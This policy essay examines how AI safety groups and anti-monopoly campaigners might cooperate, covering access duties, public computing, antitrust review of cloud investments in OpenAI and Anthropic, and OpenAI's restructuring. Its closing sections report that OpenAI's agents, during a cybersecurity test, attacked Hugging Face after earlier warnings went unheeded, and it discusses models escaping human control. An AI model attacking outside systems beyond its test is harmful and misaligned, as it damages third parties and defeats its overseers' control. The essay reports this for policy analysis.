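No sensible utility law works like this. Narechania and Sitaraman describe the usual duty as one to serve all comers "with limited exceptions". American railroads, for example, must carry even toxic chemicals such as chlorine if the shipment meets the safety rules for packing and transport. But without any duty, Anthropic could turn the start-up away for being a rival and cite safety as the reason, much as AT&T did with the Hush-A-Phone. A good exception would let Anthropic refuse the anonymous customer but not the start-up, if it was as trustworthy as the other security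 companies Anthropic had approved.

The exception could read:

> A developer may limit access to a capability if tests confirmed by the regulator show that it could substantially help someone cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack. The developer must apply the same written criteria to every applicant, including its own divisions and business partners. The criteria may cover only the applicant's identity, purpose, security and supervision of users. The developer must explain any refusal in writing within 30 days, and the applicant may appeal to the regulator. The limit ends after one year unless the regulator renews it.

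This wording ties the limit to a dangerous capability, so a developer could not use it to withhold a model that was merely profitable. Applicants that Anthropic turned down could still buy Fable at the normal price. They would get Mythos only after winning an appeal, because wrongly delaying an applicant usually does less harm than giving a weapon-maker access for a month. The expiry date matters because a capability that is rare today may be in every free model a year later, and limiting access would then no longer protect anyone.

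The regulator would need its own experts to check the developer's tests. If it just accepted the developer's results, the developer could decide which products to keep from rivals.

The words "its own divisions" matter because equal-service rules usually require a company to treat its own businesses like outside customers. A developer that kept a powerful model from the public but used it to build its own products would break that rule. It could comply by releasing the model, which might be dangerous, or by restricting its own use. The law should always allow the second option and let safety testing continue in the meantime. AI safety groups might welcome this, because many worry about models that companies use only internally.

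Checking customers mostly protects against misuse. If a model might escape human control, a vaccine laboratory could lose control of it as easily as anyone else. The regulator would then need the power to cut off everyone's access, including the developer's.

### What public computing could do

A public option gives customers an alternative to private companies without forcing those companies to change their business. Narechania and Sitaraman compare the cloud market to others in which a public supplier puts pressure on private prices this way. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own together as a cooperative. Its users would control it, and no large platform could raise their rent or copy their ideas.

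Such a cloud could make safety research less dependent on what companies choose to show. With enough public computing power, researchers could run an open model, examine its internal workings, train copies to misbehave, and publish the results without worrying that a company would cut off their access.

The same computers can make AI more capable. A university team with a large computing grant might find a cheaper way to train models, and every frontier developer could copy it from the published paper. Governments may also want public computing power to run the most advanced AI rather than to check it. In a 2026 letter on "strategic compute", OpenAI argued for capacity that would let government deploy frontier AI "when national security and public purpose demand it". OpenAI would be a likely supplier of the models, so that kind of public computing could make the government more dependent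 on the company.

### What governments have built so far

California's SB 53 provides for a public cloud called CalCompute, but as far as the state's public records show, it has no funding. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. The law assigns the planning to a consortium of 14 unpaid members, who must report to the Legislature through the state's Government Operations Agency by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only when the Legislature funds it.

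In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said the funding was pending and the consortium was waiting for it. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of required reports, showed no filing in August. The California Legislature's amendments to the *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), passed on 1 September, included $17 million for the Government Operations Agency, all of it for other projects. CalCompute could have money elsewhere in the budget, but the report looks very unlikely to be finished by January. One private group has asked for donations on Manifund, a fundraising site, to write the report itself.

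California's public universities may build a public alternative sooner. According to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), all three public systems are considering or discussing alternatives to commercial AI. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year for a more independent AI network. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI cost at least $10 per user per month, and at that price $21 million would pay for 175,000 people for a year. The university is still buying commercial AI, and it announced another deal with OpenAI in the same week as the report.

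The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computing power and data, is further along. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but is now becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026). On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a centre to run it, with $35 million over five years. By then the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

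Narechania and Sitaraman wanted NAIRR to be "a true public option" rather than a way for government to buy computing power from the dominant companies. NAIRR is only partly a public option. The new centre will mostly coordinate existing resources, and $7 million a year would not pay for much new capacity. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who wants to publish something damaging about one of these companies may be safer using a university's supercomputer than computing power the company donated.

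NAIRR's four goals include advancing what NSF calls "AI interpretability, security and trust", but the first is to speed up AI and the discoveries it makes possible. Figures on how much computing time goes to each goal, unlike the headline numbers of projects and students, would show whether NAIRR is mainly a safety project or mainly a way to make AI more capable.

NAIRR is probably too small to train a frontier model on its own. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts the pilot's capacity at about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly equal to 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running one project at full speed on all of that capacity would still take about ten months to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 53 begins to apply. Real training runs are much less efficient, so one would take longer, and hundreds of other teams would have to wait. Larger public programmes could eventually change this. The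 coalition lists $400 million for New York's Empire AI and €7 billion for Europe's public supercomputers between 2021 and 2027.

Switzerland has gone a step further and trained its own model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus needed about

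6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a sixteenth of SB 53's threshold.

The Swiss team published Apertus's weights, its training code, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Safety researchers can therefore study how a behaviour developed, which they usually cannot do with a commercial model. But Apertus is much weaker than the leading models, and some of the behaviour that worries AI safety groups may appear only in stronger ones. A version strong enough to show that behaviour might be too dangerous to publish.

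An open public model may not do much to reduce monopoly power either. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-source AI can challenge the leading companies while those companies control chips and cloud computing. Amazon, for example, built its own database service on MongoDB, an open-source product. Cloud companies could sell access to a free public model in the same way. Anti-monopoly groups that accept this argument have less reason to insist on publishing the weights of every powerful model, which makes a compromise easier.

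### Designs both movements could support

Equal access to cloud computing, combined with checks on large customers, is probably the easiest design for both movements to accept. A cloud company could not refuse or overcharge a rival developer. It would have to confirm who was renting tens of thousands of chips and whether they had any licence the law required. A small business with an ordinary website would face no extra checks.

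Separating cloud companies from AI development would stop them favouring particular developers, which anti-monopoly groups want, and would also give AI safety groups gatekeepers with no models of their own. AI safety groups should probably ask for licences on very large training runs in the same bill, in case cheaper computing power attracts less careful developers. Anti-monopoly groups might accept licences if the government charged small applicants less and could not cap the number it granted. They would withdraw their support immediately if the bill gave one "safe" developer an exclusive licence.

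Both sides could also support public computing power with rules about its use. A public cloud might reserve a third of its computing time for safety research and require an independent review before any training run above 10²⁵ operations. Apertus was small enough that it would not have needed a review. Without such rules, AI safety groups could reasonably worry that they were campaigning for faster AI development at public expense.

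CalCompute would be a good place to try this, because nobody has yet decided who may use it. Encode and the Economic Security Project, which works on economic power, are partners in the coalition that wants it built. The consortium has to recommend which users and projects to support, and three of its 14 seats are for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar experts.

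## Antitrust scrutiny of investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

The United States has no law separating cloud companies from AI developers, so regulators have had to apply ordinary competition law to the ties between them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic without buying either company. American and British regulators examined these investments between 2023 and 2025 and blocked none of them.

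### What the investors got

In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to answer questions about their deals, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The result was the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that combines the companies' internal documents with these publicly reported figures:

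| Investor and developer | Investment | Cloud spending promised in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The FTC's staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that agrees to spend some of the money on the investor's services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer promises to spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, the investor gets $4 billion worth of shares and most of its cash back as sales, though it has to pay for the chips and electricity. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

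In several deals, the investor also receives part of the developer's revenue. At least one agreement gave the investor's executives a right to consult with or advise the developer. Another effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model to its own customers until it was on the investor's cloud. Such a clause could hinder a cautious release, in which a developer watches how a few customers use a model before offering it more widely.

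The investors also learned a lot. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If he was right, Microsoft might have continued developing a dangerous model even if OpenAI had decided to stop work on it.

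The staff recommended watching for three problems. Cloud companies might withhold computing power or talent from other developers, their partners might find it hard to leave, and the companies might use confidential information to compete with those partners. The report made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Seven months later, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

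### Why merger law missed the deals

American merger law can apply to a minority stake, but the authorities have to find out about it first. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares in advance. This requirement does not cover non-voting shares, which Amazon and Google reportedly held in Anthropic. A promise to buy cloud computing is an ordinary supply contract, even when it comes with an investment.

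The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, can consider more than voting rights. It can act when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which is less than control, and again if that influence grows into control. When the CMA examined the Anthropic deals, the target also needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product in the country. The CMA has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes known.

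The CMA closed its investigation of Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet either the turnover test or the 25% share-of-supply test, as Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reports. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* lists Amazon's rights to advise Anthropic on significant business issues and to hear first of any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA thought that consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence, according to the blog Competition Intelligence (2024), but it never decided whether they did in this case. UK sales were a poor measure of Anthropic's importance, because it was already one of the world's leading AI developers.

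On 19 November 2024, the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and loans that could convert into more of them, and its contracts to supply computing power and sell Anthropic's models were not exclusive. But the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* also describes a side letter giving Google consultation rights. Google and Anthropic first signed a version of it in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights by accident in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon, and an authority can do little about an investor's rights when it finds out about them so late.

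The CMA found more influence in the OpenAI case but still could not act. It began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. In February 2023 it declined to investigate a further $10 billion investment because Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By 2025 it was too late to review the 2019 deal, so the CMA could only consider whether Microsoft had moved from influence to control.

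On 5 March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence", but OpenAI had found other investors, and in January Microsoft had given up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. The CMA added that its decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership. Digital rights campaigners, including the group Foxglove, criticised the outcome, according to National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

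An investor can avoid review by starting early and adding to its position gradually. Britain has closed part of this gap. Since January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal when one company alone has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the other has some link to Britain. But the CMA must still find that the investor gains at least material influence over the other company, so the new test would not have changed its view of Google's stake in Anthropic.

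The investigation may have done some good even though it ended without a case. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and press reports cited by the FTC's staff linked this to antitrust scrutiny. OpenAI also became more forthcoming with the CMA. It first said Microsoft had no material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was giving examples of the pressure Microsoft could apply. Companies may not complain about an investor they depend on until they have alternatives.

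### Google's stake in Anthropic

The American case over Google's search engine came closest to undoing one of these investments. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI investments because AI companies might come to rival its search engine, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025).

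Anthropic went to court on 14 February 2025, saying that the Justice Department's proposed remedy in the Google search monopoly case had "blindsided" it (MLex, *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told*, 2025). Google had by then invested about $3 billion in Anthropic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*). Anthropic warned in a filing that a rushed sale of Google's stake could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money (MediaPost, *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*). It argued that weakening Anthropic would give its much larger rivals more market power.

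A sale of Google's shares could have hurt Anthropic's next round of fundraising, though Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already paid because another investor would have bought the shares. If a rushed sale cut the share price by a fifth, Anthropic would have to issue 25% more shares to raise the same amount. Other investors might also have wondered who would replace Google. The worry was plausible because Anthropic needed new capital to keep up, but a longer deadline for the sale would have reduced it.

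On 7 March the US Department of Justice dropped the forced sale from its proposal. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence from the case pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future deals instead. The filing doesn't say whether Anthropic's argument had changed the department's mind. Mintz saw the change mainly as a sign that the Trump administration would regulate AI less closely than its predecessor.

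Anthropic opposed the milder proposal too. Mehta refused its request to take part in this stage of the case (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*), but in May it filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from someone outside the case. Anthropic argued that having to give notice would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, and that without such investments only the largest technology companies would dominate the frontier (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

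This was a weaker argument than the one against a forced sale, because large companies regularly notify the authorities of acquisitions and still make them. TechNet, one of the two trade groups that signed the brief, had opposed California's SB 1047 the year before. An anti-monopoly campaigner could fairly conclude that Anthropic behaves like other technology companies when its funding is at stake.

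On 2 September 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), Mehta refused to make Google report its AI investments because they had nothing to do with its illegal conduct. He let Google keep its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", since chatbots might become the first serious threat to Google's search engine in years. He also found that AI companies had access to plenty of capital, which makes Anthropic's warnings about losing Google's money less convincing.

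### Investments and inquiries in 2026

The sums have since grown. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore has money in both OpenAI and one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, beginning the process of selling its shares to the public. OpenAI has been preparing to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Losing one investor would hurt Anthropic much less now than in early 2025, so the best argument against a forced sale is much weaker.

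Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors and is meant to protect the company's mission. This arrangement limits what Google, Amazon and future shareholders can demand. It also leaves a few people with a great deal of private power, which is unlikely to reassure anti-monopoly campaigners.

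The FTC has opened a new inquiry into harm to consumers rather than investments. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the agency had begun the inquiry earlier in the year and expected to demand information within weeks. The news came a day after the White House safety pledge (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). This time the FTC is investigating an organisation from the AI safety side, the model tester METR, as well as the developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

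### Investors' power over safety decisions

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 is the best evidence in these cases that an investor can affect how a developer is governed. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss him, and it did so after giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom signed a petition, organised by the staff themselves, threatening to leave unless the board took him back. The board reinstated him within four days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but it called Microsoft an influential actor rather than the driver of events.

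An AI safety group should worry about this whatever it thinks of Altman, because a board cannot easily stop a reckless chief executive if an investor will hire everyone who objects. Still, neither the FTC nor the CMA published an example of an investor telling a developer to skip a safety test. Both were looking for harm to competition, and they left many confidential details out of what they published.

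Fixed costs may now put more pressure on developers than consultation rights do. According to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe more than $10 billion every three months, whether or not it released a new model. It could still use the computers to run its existing models, but a long pause would become very expensive. Merger law does not treat this pressure as influence unless the developer depends heavily on one supplier.

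Cutting off investment could reduce or increase that pressure. A developer with less money might build fewer data centres and race less, or it might rush its models out, as a Gemini company separated from Google might. AI safety groups have a reason to protect Anthropic's funding if they think a careful company at the frontier improves the whole industry, but little reason if they think Anthropic mainly adds another competitor to the race. Anthropic's claim to care about safety does not settle which view is right, particularly since its largest safety commitments now depend on its rivals.

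### AI safety groups' absence

AI safety groups seem to have taken almost no part in these cases. Law360 lists friend-of-the-court briefs in the Google case from Anthropic, the American Economic Liberties Project, the American Antitrust Institute and a union of Google workers. It lists none from an AI safety group, though it may not include every filing.

The evidence from the other inquiries is weaker. The FTC's study relied on documents from the five companies, so outsiders had no formal role. The CMA invited public comments, and CCIA (2024), a trade association for large technology companies, argued in response that Amazon and Anthropic faced hundreds of competitors. The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI does not mention any submission from an AI safety group, though a group could have written privately.

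This absence is understandable, because competition authorities can act only on harm to competition, and a small group might not spend its money on a brief that a judge would consider irrelevant. But the court heard from Anthropic about what would happen if the company lost Google's support, and apparently heard nothing from independent people who care about the same risks. An anti-monopoly group could easily interpret silence about the funding of a supposedly careful company as loyalty to that company.

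Campaigning for mandatory advance notice of large AI investments would be a good first step for the two movements. Anti-monopoly groups would learn about side letters while the authorities still had time to act. AI safety groups could ask for the notice to cover any contract term that penalises a developer for delaying a model or gives an investor a say in safety decisions. Congress would probably have to pass the requirement, since Mehta refused to impose it on Google, and Anthropic might well oppose it again. If AI safety groups supported it anyway, anti-monopoly campaigners would have good evidence that those groups are independent.

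## Social media campaigners and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

AI safety groups apparently stayed out of the cases about investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, but they fought hard over who would control OpenAI. Several of their allies in that fight had spent years campaigning against Facebook and Google.

### From social media to AI

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018 to oppose products built to capture people's attention. In a March 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma", he and his co-founder Aza Raskin described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, because algorithms were already choosing what billions of people saw. They called generative AI the second contact and feared that society would again come to depend on the technology before setting rules for it. Because they blamed social media's harms on competition,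 their argument extended easily to AI companies. A platform that stops showing teenagers upsetting videos may lose their attention to a rival, much as a developer that tests a model for longer may lose customers.

The Tech Oversight Project began in 2022 as a campaign for antitrust bills to restrain the largest technology companies. In December 2023, it and its partners wrote to the White House about AI, complaining that five of those companies had bought 73 AI start-ups. They did not mention catastrophic risk. Eighteen months later, the project released "The OpenAI Files" with the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) accuses OpenAI of repeatedly putting product launches ahead of responsible development. Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's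 director, wanted officials to treat OpenAI "with the wariness they've developed for other Big Tech companies".

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on protecting users from 2009 to 2015 and later returned as a consultant on Instagram. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that Mark Zuckerberg and other executives had not acted on his warnings about how often teenagers on Instagram received unwanted sexual advances. In April 2025 he signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, alongside the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Oversight Project and Encode. His signature suggests that he saw a familiar problem in a company that would answer mainly to its investors, though it doesn't prove that he expects a catastrophe.

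### What they had learned

Facebook was 18 years old when senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. By then the company had billions of users and plenty of money for lobbying, so campaigners concluded that they should act earlier next time. OpenAI's restructuring gave them an unusually clear deadline, because state attorneys general could demand changes before the company completed it but would have found it much harder to undo the deal once new investors held shares.

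The campaigners had also learned to distrust voluntary promises. In its April 2025 letter, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give its long-term safety team 20% of its computing power, and of supporting regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework, but the older one, which contains its strictest promises, remains largely voluntary.

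Product liability was another idea from the social media campaigns. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers got around this by suing over the design of the product, such as endless scrolling, as they might sue a carmaker over bad brakes. The approach may suit AI better, because a chatbot generates the text itself, so its developer cannot easily blame another user. Parents have already brought such claims against AI companies.

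Campaigners also wanted to protect whistleblowers, because much of what outsiders know about Instagram's effects on teenagers came from people inside the company. "The OpenAI Files" describes agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI, backed by threats to take away shares they had already earned. Someone worried about a dangerous model could have lost a fortune by speaking publicly. Psst.org, which helps whistleblowers, also signed the April letter.

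### Where the comparison fails

These lessons are less useful against a catastrophe. Social media companies could survey their users, so their staff often knew about the harm before the public did. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and until then no law could have helped an employee report it.

Those models were also unreleased. The danger arose while OpenAI was still testing them, so a campaigner who watches for products becoming popular would have missed it.

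The remedies differ as well. Facebook's engineers knew how to make a feed less addictive, and doing so mainly required the company to accept lower profits. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control a model far more capable than people, so a developer with perfect incentives could still fail. Better incentives would help, but the public may also need the power to stop developers from building such a model.

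A fight over who controlled a company was therefore a good opportunity for the two movements to work together. People worried about addictive chatbots or about extinction could both want a board that could put safety ahead of sales.

### The complaints about OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

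In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement with one in which a public benefit corporation would run the business. Directors of this type of for-profit company balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Public Citizen had been complaining for almost a year by then. In January 2024 its president, Robert Weissman, asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to investigate whether the nonprofit should be dissolved. His main evidence was Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the nonprofit's board dismissed him. Public Citizen (2024) argues that the for-profit side won that dispute, although the law required the nonprofit to be in charge.

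Weissman wanted any proceeds to go to charities that work on AI ethics and safety. He cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that the state required to give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations after it transferred its assets to a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI's nonprofit had reported assets of about $18.5 million, while the business it controlled was worth $86 billion. Weissman argued that a fair price had to include the value of that control and the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap.

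Public Citizen wrote to Bonta at least three more times. In the third letter, described in Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, the consumer group used the concerns of AI safety researchers as evidence in a complaint about charity law. It cited the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders and the company's decision to replace their team with one headed by Altman.

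More than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations also petitioned Bonta. They accused OpenAI of letting investors profit from charitable assets, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. Like Public Citizen, they wanted the public to receive what it was owed.

Not For Private Gain instead argued in its April 2025 letter that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because its job was to see that AGI went well and money could not buy back its influence over a leading developer. A fair price would have been enough if the nonprofit had existed mainly to make grants. The letter compares the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

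The signatories included ten former OpenAI staff, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Public Citizen, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project did not sign, so the letter was more a collaboration with accountability groups than with the organised anti-monopoly movement. "The OpenAI Files", which the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project published together that June, was stronger evidence of cooperation. The two groups drew on more than 200 sources and called for OpenAI to keep its profit caps and put its mission first.

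In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI argued that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission "in the face of intense competition from for-profit companies" (OpenAI, 2025). It had also complained that competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. This was a real disadvantage, because training frontier models costs billions of dollars. The campaigners replied that a competitive advantage would serve the mission only if humanity was better off with OpenAI winning. They thought the main reason to believe that was its nonprofit structure, which OpenAI was about to give up. They also quoted Altman from 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

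### The subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing the company over the same issue. Encode had filed a brief supporting his request to block the restructuring. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it before a trial. The next month Bonta's office declined to join the lawsuit because it did not see how Musk's action served the public interest (Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), so campaigners who wanted Bonta's help had good reason to keep their distance from Musk.

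In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI accused its most powerful critics, many of whom stood to profit if it failed, of sponsoring a false story about it. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to his account in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said his group received a nearly identical subpoena.

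OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors because Encode had sided with Musk in the case. He called delivery by a sheriff's deputy standard procedure, The Decoder reported. Calvin said Musk had no involvement with Encode.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying for a brief that supported him, but it is much harder to see why it needed Calvin's messages about a California bill. A small nonprofit also has to pay lawyers to respond to a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. For groups considering an alliance, the request for private communications may have been the most worrying part, because a company they oppose might later demand the messages they exchanged while planning together.

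### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general had more power than the campaigners because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented the people OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to benefit, which meant all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says she began it in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers.

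On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the April letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributes the change to pressure from her and Bonta. The letter may have helped, but her review had started six months earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that the campaigners caused the change.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing to terms with both offices. The results differed considerably from what the April letter had asked for:

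| What Not For Private Gain wanted | What OpenAI agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No caps; the nonprofit gets 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and possibly more shares later |
| The nonprofit owns any AGI that OpenAI builds | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is closer to AGI | OpenAI publishes the charter containing the promise, but the new company's certificate of incorporation leaves it out |
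| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | Most directors are independent, as judged by the company's own board |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | They can enforce these terms and the nonprofit directors' duties |

The most important concession for catastrophic risk lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The terms, published by the California Attorney General (2025), also bar the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions. The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep reducing risks to "teens and others", so it covers the main concerns of both sets of campaigners.

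The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, though this is a weaker check because all but one of the nonprofit's own directors also sat on the company's board. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, so a director who often delayed profitable models could lose their seat.

The nonprofit's financial interests may also conflict with caution. It will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The committee that decides whether to delay a model therefore belongs to an organisation that could gain a lot from fast growth.

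Campaigners disagreed about the result. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He had wanted the charity's money moved to independent foundations, whereas the AI safety campaigners mainly wanted someone inside OpenAI with the power to stop a dangerous model. The result gave the safety campaigners much of what they wanted but gave him almost nothing. An alliance can survive such a disagreement only if its partners agree in advance on which result they would accept.

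### A year under the agreement

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. It left in place the agreements with the attorneys general, which campaigners still treated as binding that September. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified under oath in the case that the committee had formally asked OpenAI twice to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony counts against Weissman's claim that control was illusory, though the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

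Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report assessed 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general:

| Assessment | Commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

These are the campaigners' own judgments. The large "presumed" group shows how little outsiders can check, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval rights.

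The Hugging Face hack was the hardest test so far. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's cybersecurity tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the hack, because the models were not on sale. Its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models might have prevented it, if its part-time members had known enough to use that authority.

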